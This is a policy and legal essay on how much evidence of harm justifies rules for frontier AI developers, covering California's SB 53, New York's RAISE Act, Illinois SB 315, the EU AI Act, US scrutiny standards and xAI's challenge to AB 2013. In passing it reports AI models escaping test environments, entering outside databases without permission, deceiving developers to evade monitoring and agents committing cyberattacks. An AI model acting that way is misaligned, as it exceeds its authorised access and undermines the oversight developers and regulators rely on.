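# Evidence of harm as a basis for rules on frontier AI developers, and when evidence about one kind of party counts against another

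## What has to be shown, and who has to be convinced

Governments usually justify imposing duties on private companies by pointing to harm that has happened or probably will. Such harm is hard to show for frontier AI developers, because they hold most of the information about their own models and the worst outcomes lawmakers worry about have not occurred. Three American states and the European Union have still passed rules, and stricter proposals are now circulating.

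A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most computationally intensive general AI models. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A developer counts as "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

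One modest proposal would require every frontier AI developer to report any case in which a model acts outside its test environment, the closed-off set of computers on which the developer tries it out. Something similar is under discussion in California. The Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting, and cited dozens of recent escapes from test environments. The panel behind the recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this is law yet, and legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

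### What the law already requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when releasing a new model, and to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services no later than 15 days after discovering it. When an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A developer may not retaliate against the employees who manage these risks if they report a serious danger.

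Large developers must also publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. The fines in SB 53 apply only to large developers, so a smaller company above the computing threshold must report incidents but faces no fine under the law for failing to do so.

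An escape from a test environment would often fall outside the reporting duty. The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident in four ways:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
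- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a model escapes a test and copies another company's customer list without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the incident probably fits none of these. The example duty would cover it.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers send reports to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and the reporting period begins once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. The final version omits the whistleblower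 protections and outside audits that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois went further with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. California has so far passed two laws on who may audit and to what standard, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The governor's new recommendations include compulsory independent testing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois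 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already work as a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models across the country.

The European Union's AI Act covers more developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include serious harm to property or the environment, with no billion-dollar minimum, so a damaging escape outside California's definition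 could still be reportable under the Act.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Incident reports due | Annual outside audit | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
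| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2, 2027 | "Without undue delay" | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

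Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would in its original form stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting. For the example duty, this drafting choice could matter more than any amount of evidence, because under the original clause a state that had documented hundreds of escapes would still have no power to add a duty to report them.

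### Harm and the risk of harm

Harm is injury or loss that has already happened, while risk is the chance that it will happen. All three state laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The duty to publish a framework is based on this risk and applies even if nobody has ever been hurt, whereas the duty to report incidents mostly begins after someone has been hurt.

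Evidence of harm can also be evidence of risk, but only with an extra step in the argument. Suppose a model leaves its test environment and reads files on a stranger's server. The harm is real but modest, consisting of the intrusion and the cost of cleaning up after it. The event is also a sign of catastrophic risk only if the same behavior, in a more capable model or on a more sensitive server, could injure people. An advocate of rules who wants to show that risk has to argue that it could, and an opponent can't answer that argument by pointing only to the cleanup cost.

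Some risks that were once conjecture have now been documented. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, gives examples of models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers risk locking in bad policy if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. According to the report, SB 53 eases this dilemma by generating evidence for later laws.

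That is a fair argument for requiring less proof for a reporting duty than for a power to shut models down, since a state can hardly produce complete incident data before it has collected any. But ignorance alone isn't a sufficient reason for a reporting duty. If it were, a legislature could make any company report anything. The state still needs some reason to think there is something to find, and the known escapes provide one for the example duty.

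### Five kinds of evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 cites in its opening section, draws on empirical research, historical analysis, modeling and simulations. Sorting this material by how people came to know it helps in judging a particular rule.

Incident records are collections of reported events in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. A list of escapes proves that escapes happen, but nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many tests the developers ran. The public will see little of the official lists because California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests and promise only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively.

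A survey of safety staff could reveal escapes that companies never disclosed, or show how many companies keep the logs they would need to notice one. The results are reliable only if respondents are candid, and people with something to hide may not respond.

Case studies and testimony can describe a few events in detail. Rif Saurous works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, CalMatters reported, Saurous said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they keep getting work. An incident database probably wouldn't capture that pressure. But this is one person's account, and a senator could not tell from it how common the pressure is or whether it has changed any audit.

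In tests and experiments, researchers deliberately create the conditions they want to study, and nobody has to get hurt. They can build a test environment with an intentional security hole, run a model there a thousand times and count how often it escapes, then change one instruction and repeat the test. The counts hold for those conditions, but they don't show how far the results apply to a developer's everyday use of the model.

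A forecast is an inference from what people know now to what is likely later. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve. Opponents of regulation make forecasts too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and forecasts of catastrophe should be checked for their assumptions in the same way.

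### Legislators, agencies and courts

Legislators face no fixed standard of proof. They can act on a hearing, a run of news stories or a reasonable worry, and the findings in SB 53 (the statements of fact that explain the law) refer to "concern" about what advanced systems could do. Governors also have to be convinced, and they may want something other than more proof of harm. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the duties in the original RAISE bill were broad and not specific enough.

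Agencies have only the powers a statute gives them, and they usually have to explain a decision from the record, meaning the evidence they had when they made it. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules under the RAISE Act. It might try to add test-environment escapes by regulation, though the statute's definition of a critical safety incident could block that. On incident reporting, SB 53 expressly authorizes California's Office of Emergency Services to write regulations for one purpose, accepting equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's. The example duty therefore almost certainly needs a bill in California.

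Courts get involved only when somebody sues. A developer might argue that a compulsory report is forced speech, and the level of scrutiny the judge applied would then determine how strong the state's evidence had to be. Evidence that satisfied a legislature can fail in court. In 2005 California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, relying on psychological studies that linked the games to aggression. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), partly because the studies showed a correlation and did not prove that the games caused minors to act aggressively.

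Litigation can also change a law before any judge looks at the evidence. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while suits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A suit over one company's conduct differs from a challenge to a rule in what has to be shown. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, has to prove claims about that company, while a rule for every frontier developer needs evidence about the group.

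### The order of work

Anyone making or checking the case for the example duty will waste less effort by first identifying who has to be convinced and then working out what evidence would convince them.

1. Find the test the rule will face. A duty to report is compelled disclosure, which US courts may treat as forced speech. A shutdown order raises other questions, and EU institutions work under their own doctrines. Until this is settled nobody can say how much evidence is enough.
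2. Gather each kind of evidence, and write down what each one cannot establish. Ten documented escapes plus an experiment on the same behavior will usually persuade more than twenty escapes.
3. Check whether borrowed evidence transfers, meaning whether facts about one set of parties justify a rule for another. If all the known escapes come from two companies, the case for binding a third depends on whether it runs similar models in similar tests. Evidence from airlines or government laboratories needs a longer argument.
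4. Match the rule to the evidence. The Governor of California has put wider incident reporting in one package with an emergency shutdown power and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. Dozens of escapes are good evidence for the reporting duty. They give some support to the shutdown power and very little to the cap, which needs evidence about AI systems that build other AI systems.
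5. Write the record, objections included, before the vote. California and New York put findings into their statutes. The Illinois Act goes straight from its title to its definitions, so a lawyer defending it would have to find the legislature's reasons in hearings and committee papers.

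## How much evidence US courts ask of a statute

If a developer challenged the example duty in court, the judge would decide what kind of law it is before considering arguments about escapes. That decision largely determines how much evidence the state needs. A state can win without evidence if its law regulates only how a company does business, but it can lose even with many published studies supporting it if the law dictates what a company says on a disputed subject.

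How much evidence a court requires depends first on whether the law regulates conduct or speech. A power to shut down a dangerous model and a duty to hire an auditor both regulate conduct. Courts would normally ask only whether such a law has a rational basis, although a developer might argue that a model's output is speech. A duty to publish or report involves speech, and the test then depends on whether that speech is commercial. Advertising is commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also counts some facts about a company's products and operations that customers or investors could use. Courts review rules on commercial speech under either a lenient test for factual disclosures or intermediate scrutiny.

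Most other compelled speech gets strict scrutiny, as do laws that single out a subject or a type of speaker. California ran into this with a law protecting workers who skip meetings about their employer's political or religious views. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold*, the court applied strict scrutiny because the law took effect only when an employer gave an opinion on those subjects. (Congress faces a separate test when it lets people sue state governments for money, as in *Board of Trustees v. Garrett* and *Nevada v. Hibbs*.)

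Who bears the burden of proof depends on the level of scrutiny. Under rational basis review, the challenger must refute every conceivable justification for the statute, while at higher levels the government must prove its own justification.

### Ordinary economic regulation

In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that required cable television operators to get a local franchise but exempted systems serving buildings under common ownership. Companies that linked separately owned buildings argued that the distinction made no sense. Congress had not explained it, but the Court upheld the law for reasons the justices could imagine, such as the likelihood that a system serving one owner would be small. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

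Governments still lose occasionally. In *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (2008), the Ninth Circuit rejected part of California's licensing scheme for pest controllers who used no pesticides. The state argued that these workers needed to know about pesticides because they might come across them. But it required a license for workers who dealt with mice, rats and pigeons and exempted those who dealt with bats and raccoons, even though the exempted workers were more likely to come across pesticides. Because the exemption contradicted the state's explanation, more data would not have helped.

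An AI law would have to contradict itself in a similar way to fail this test. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a crude way to pick out dangerous models, but a state could answer that more computation usually brings more capability, and a court would accept that. The shutdown power in the Governor of California's package would probably pass just as easily, even though it would burden a developer far more than having to file a report. In US law, the amount of proof required depends much more on whether a rule affects speech than on how great a burden it imposes.

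### Factual disclosures

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer whose advertisement told potential clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio had no survey showing that clients were confused, but the Court said it didn't need one because the risk of confusion was obvious.

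California failed even this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). The state had required unlicensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to say on their premises and in their advertising that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Supreme Court required a harm that was more than "purely hypothetical", and California had nothing to suggest that women were mistaken about the centers. The rule was also a heavy burden, since a center with a two-word billboard might have had to add a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

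The example duty appears to pass this test, because dozens of escapes are not hypothetical and a short report on each one would be a small burden for a frontier developer.

But a disclosure requirement can lose this lenient review if the evidence behind it is disputed. California requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals known to the state to cause cancer, and it listed the weedkiller glyphosate after an international agency called it a probable carcinogen. The US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the glyphosate warning was controversial, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for the growers. A state that made developers announce that their models could cause mass deaths would run the same risk, while asking them for the date and circumstances of an escape is much safer.

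Courts also disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies outside misleading advertising. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., extended it to country-of-origin labels on meat in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014). A year later, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the same court refused to extend it to a duty to report whether products contained minerals that financed war in Congo. The majority also found the claim that the reports would reduce the fighting speculative. A state with good evidence of escapes could fail for the same reason if it couldn't explain what it would do with reports of them.

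### Intermediate scrutiny and predictive judgments

Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must directly advance a substantial government interest without being much broader than necessary. In commercial speech cases, lawyers call this the *Central Hudson* test, after a 1980 decision about advertising by electric companies.

*Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) is the standard example of a government defending a rule with almost no evidence. Scott Fane, an accountant in Florida, wanted to approach businesses directly to offer his services. Florida's accountancy board banned this because it feared fraud and a loss of independence among accountants. The board had no studies or anecdotes, from Florida or anywhere else, only an affidavit from a former chairman that mostly restated the fear. The Supreme Court ruled for Fane and held that a government must show that the harms it describes are real and that its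 rule will reduce them to a material degree. Two years later, in *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Florida Bar brought survey evidence to a similar dispute and won.

California made much the same mistake when it banned firearm advertising that appeared attractive to minors. In *Junior Sports Magazines v. Bonta* (2023, opinions by Lee and VanDyke), the Ninth Circuit assumed in the state's favor that the law covered only commercial speech. Protecting children from guns is about as strong an interest as a state can claim, but California still lost because it had little beyond speculation to connect the advertisements with minors getting guns illegally. In March 2026 the attorney general and the companies jointly asked for a permanent injunction against the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s Unconstitutional Kids Gun Ad Law is Fully Blocked* (2026).

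A government may act before the harm is complete. In 1992 Congress ordered cable operators to carry local broadcast channels, predicting that operators would otherwise drop them and that free local television would decline. The Supreme Court considered the law twice, in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994 and 1997). In 1994 the Court accepted that legislators often have to make forecasts without complete data, and that judges owe Congress's predictions substantial deference. But it also required the harms to be "real, not merely conjectural", and it sent the case back because the record did not show how many stations were in trouble because cable operators had dropped them.

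The parties spent another 18 months collecting evidence, and the record grew to tens of thousands of pages. It included a 1988 government survey in which 280 of 912 stations reported that cable systems had dropped them or refused to carry them. In 1997 the Court upheld the law five to four. The majority held that Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, without deciding whether its forecast was correct, and considered evidence from after the law's passage as well as before. A legislature that passes an AI law with little evidence on record may therefore get a chance to add more later, though it can't count on one.

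How much evidence counts as substantial depends partly on how surprising the claim is. In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), Missouri defended its limits on donations to political candidates with modest evidence: an affidavit from a state senator, some newspaper reports and a ballot measure that 74 percent of voters had supported. The Supreme Court found this enough because the idea that large donations can corrupt politicians was neither new nor implausible. Justice David Souter wrote that the amount of evidence required rises and falls "with the novelty and plausibility of the justification raised".

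Under this sliding scale, a state regulating AI needs less evidence for modest claims. People already accept that an intruder in a stranger's computer does damage, so a state could justify a duty to report such intrusions with a short list of cases. The claim that an AI system might permanently escape human control and kill people is newer, and many judges would find it less plausible. A state relying on that claim would probably need experiments and expert testimony as well as incident reports.

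*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the most useful recent case for anyone defending a rule based on a forecast of harm. Congress had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, fearing that China would use the app to collect data on the app's roughly 170 million American users. TikTok objected that the government had not shown that China had done this. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law without dissent. China had spent years gathering data on Americans by other means, and Chinese law could compel ByteDance to help. The Court found this enough to support a reasonable inference that China might use TikTok to collect data, even if it had not yet done so.

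A state can borrow this reasoning only in part. The Court deferred to Congress on national security, the threat came from a foreign government with a long record, and the justices described their decision as narrow. A state legislature dealing with an American company's test environment has much less of this in its favor. It would do better to document a pattern and cite *TikTok* for the general point that a documented pattern can support a forecast.

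### Strict scrutiny

Under strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would work. California's violent video game law, discussed in the previous section, failed this test. The psychological studies behind it reported small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. California had not restricted violent television, although the state's main expert conceded that its effects were about the same size.

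California also relied on *Turner*, arguing that its legislature could make a predictive judgment from competing studies. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* that *Turner* applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that did not target content. He wrote that California's burden was much higher, and that because the state carried the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The same studies might well have been enough under *Turner*, so the choice of test probably decided the case.

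Governments sometimes win under strict scrutiny with little data. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign donations. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that public confidence in judges is hard to prove with documents. But nearly everyone sees the problem with a judge asking a lawyer for money, and there is no comparable agreement about frontier AI.

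### Reports of fact and reports of opinion

Most of the duties in SB 53 require developers to write something down, so the Ninth Circuit's recent cases about compelled reports are more relevant than the cases about advertising. The court has fairly consistently treated facts about a company's own business as commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny to compelled opinions.

The Ninth Circuit's drug price case, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), is a good example of lenient review. Oregon requires manufacturers to report economic information about particular drugs on the market. The court classified these reports as commercial speech and reversed a ruling for the industry, without deciding whether *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* was the right test.

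A year earlier, California had lost a case over a law requiring social media companies to tell the state how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how often they acted on each. *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2024) excerpts the opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, where the court reasoned that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, but its opinions about those policies are different.

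In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court also blocked a duty to assess the risk that a website would expose children to harmful content. Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposes such rules, predicted in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2024) that the decision would help invalidate risk assessments in AI laws too.

The clearest guide is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, from November 9, 2026, which concerned two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. It covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). SB 261 requires a wider group to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit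 Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the court split these duties:

- Companies must report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and let the requirement stand under intermediate scrutiny.
- Companies would also have had to report emissions by suppliers and customers. The court applied strict scrutiny because the figures concerned other parties' conduct, and it found that estimates would not be accurate enough to justify the burden. California had also submitted no relevant evidence that such reporting reduces emissions.
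- Climate risk reports got strict scrutiny too, because companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court thought the state could encourage voluntary reports instead.

Even in the part it won, California lost one argument for lack of evidence. It had claimed that emissions reports would prevent misleading environmental advertising, but the court said the record did not show companies routinely misleading anyone. The state kept its law because it had two other interests, informing investors and cutting emissions. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports a vote of two to one, with Judge Mark Bennett arguing that emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

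The example duty resembles the first group of emissions figures, because a developer would report what its own model did, on a known date, in its own test. The duty would be easier to defend if it were limited to those facts and did not require developers to estimate losses at other companies or track what customers' copies of the model did.

SB 53's safety frameworks and internal-use summaries are more open to challenge because they involve judgment and prediction. A challenger would compare them to climate risk reports. California could answer that a framework mostly describes what the company does with its own product, and that the company chooses the content. That answer is reasonable, but *Sanchez* makes it less certain to succeed than it seemed when the law passed.

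Keeping incident reports confidential would not necessarily remove the constitutional problem. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a California rule that required charities to give the attorney general a confidential list of their major donors. The state could not identify an investigation in which collecting the lists in advance had helped. The case concerned freedom of association, which incident reports don't affect, but a judge might still want to know whether state officials read the reports and act on them.

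### X.AI v. Bonta

xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, now before the Ninth Circuit, is the first big test of an AI disclosure law. Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources and approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law applies to models released since 2022, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing, according to an article on Mondaq.

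Elon Musk's xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It claimed that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was unconstitutionally vague. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request in early March 2026.

Bernal first held that the law probably regulates commercial speech. In extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he reasoned that the summaries help people choose between AI models. Someone who wants a model for medical questions, for instance, may want to know whether it was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence what its models say by exposing their training data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that.

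He then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*, although xAI itself had argued for *Zauderer*. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. The Mondaq article incorrectly reports that he applied *Zauderer*.

Bernal chose the stricter test but applied it leniently. He cited no survey of AI customers and no study of whether they read such summaries. His analysis of the state's interest rested almost entirely on his view that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. In *Edenfield*, by contrast, the Florida accountancy board lost because it lacked evidence. But Bernal was deciding only whether xAI was likely to win. He added that it had a "distinct possibility" of winning later if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use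 or that the law demanded more than it needed to.

xAI had an evidence problem of its own. To show that its training data contained trade secrets, it had to explain what was distinctive about the data, and it offered what Bernal called "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, in a passage quoted by Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Companies that oppose disclosure rules often say that the rules would harm them, and a court may expect specifics from them too.

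On appeal, xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). It seeks strict scrutiny, arguing that the law compels speech and discriminates by viewpoint. xAI (2026) had already criticized the Ninth Circuit's approach in a brief to the Supreme Court about the Oregon drug case, arguing that the court had greatly expanded the category of commercial speech and left it with no limit. This objection has some merit, because if any fact that might interest a buyer is commercial speech, it is hard to think of a fact about a company that isn't.

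California replies that the law gives consumers facts they can use to compare products, which it calls "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). It wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal used. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes that test as rational basis review, though the lenient test for factual disclosures is usually *Zauderer*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally argues for broad speech rights, supports the state. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, provided they place no undue burden on speech.

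A group of AI researchers tried to supply some of the missing evidence of usefulness. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that they told the court nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, which can conceal personal information, illegal material or answers to the tests used to measure the model.

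A three-judge panel heard the case on November 18, 2026, and seemed doubtful about xAI's arguments. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the judges cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosure. No ruling had appeared by December 5.

### What each outcome would mean for safety disclosure

If the panel upholds Bernal's order under *Zauderer*, states will need fairly little evidence for a duty to report facts. They will have to show that the harm is more than hypothetical and that the report is sensibly connected to it. The known escapes would be enough evidence for the example duty, and a legislature could describe them in a page of findings.

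A ruling that keeps *Central Hudson* would require more of states, which would have to show that escapes do real damage or signal real danger, and that reports would help reduce it. A state might describe an incident in which an early report would have let another company close the same security hole. This ruling seems the most likely given the hearing, and a careful legislature should plan to meet its standard. The panel could also hold only that xAI had not yet proved its case, which would leave the choice of test open.

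If xAI won a broad ruling under strict scrutiny, a state would have to prove a compelling danger and show that milder measures, such as voluntary reporting, had failed or would fail. It would want evidence that developers had concealed escapes, but a state without a reporting duty will struggle to get that. Transformer reports that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, though it also quotes supporters of AB 2013 who think xAI will probably lose. A three-judge panel normally has to follow earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, so a ruling this broad would more likely come from a larger panel of the court or from the Supreme Court. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would matter less, because neither argument has much to do with how well a state has documented harm.

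Even a clear win for California would leave open whether the incident reports required by SB 53 are commercial speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them. Customers will see only anonymized summaries of the incident reports, so a developer could argue that the reports themselves aren't commercial speech because no customer reads them. California could answer that companies have long filed confidential reports with regulators, and that investors and business customers benefit from the anonymized summaries. Evidence of that benefit, perhaps from insurers or from companies that buy AI services, would take little effort to collect now and would be useful whichever test the court picks. The Ninth Circuit's decision will not bind courts in New York or Illinois, but lawyers there will cite it.

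| Test | What the government has to show | Case it won | Case it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A reason somebody could believe; no evidence needed | *Beach Communications* (1993) | *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (2008) |
| Factual disclosure (*Zauderer*) | A harm that is more than hypothetical, uncontroversial facts and a modest burden | *Zauderer* (1985), on the omitted court costs | *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) |
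| Intermediate scrutiny | A real harm that the law will materially reduce; a reasonable forecast from substantial evidence can be enough | *Turner* (1997); *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) | *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) |
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling problem, strong proof of cause and no milder measure that would work | *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) | *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) |

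## How much evidence is asked of agencies and of EU institutions

An agency usually needs more proof than a legislature because US judges will think of their own reasons to uphold an ordinary economic statute, but not an agency's rule. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens wrote that an agency's rule must rest on the findings the agency actually made, even if the judges think it could have made others.

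An agency's statute may let it act only after it has shown a certain degree of danger. The agency must also address contrary evidence. Before adopting a rule, it normally publishes a proposal and invites comments, many of which come from the companies it wants to regulate, and it must explain why it rejected any serious objections. Federal courts have overturned rules on magnet sets (*Zen Magnets*), window blinds (*Window Covering Manufacturers*), foam insulation (*Gulf South Insulation*) and shareholder nominations (*Business Roundtable*) because the agencies gathered or handled evidence improperly.

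### Benzene and significant risk

Benzene is an industrial chemical, also present in gasoline, that can cause leukemia. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited workers' average exposure to 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air. In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 part per million. OSHA estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment and that about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

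OSHA had plenty of evidence about high exposures but hardly any about exposures of 10 parts per million. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, pointed to leukemia at that level. Three of 594 workers had died of the disease, against an expected 0.2, and none of the three seemed to have worked with more than 9 parts per million. Dow's researchers did not treat this as proof, because the three had probably handled other dangerous chemicals and the researchers had found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher exposure. OSHA instead relied on a general policy of presuming that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

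The Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. The statute defined a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit before lowering it. In his view, OSHA also had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, and could not leave industry to prove that benzene was harmless.

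Stevens illustrated the threshold with two risks. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant and act on it. The second risk is a million times greater than the first, and Stevens left the agency to decide where to draw the line between them. Only three of the nine justices joined the part of the opinion with these figures, so they are guidance and not a binding rule.

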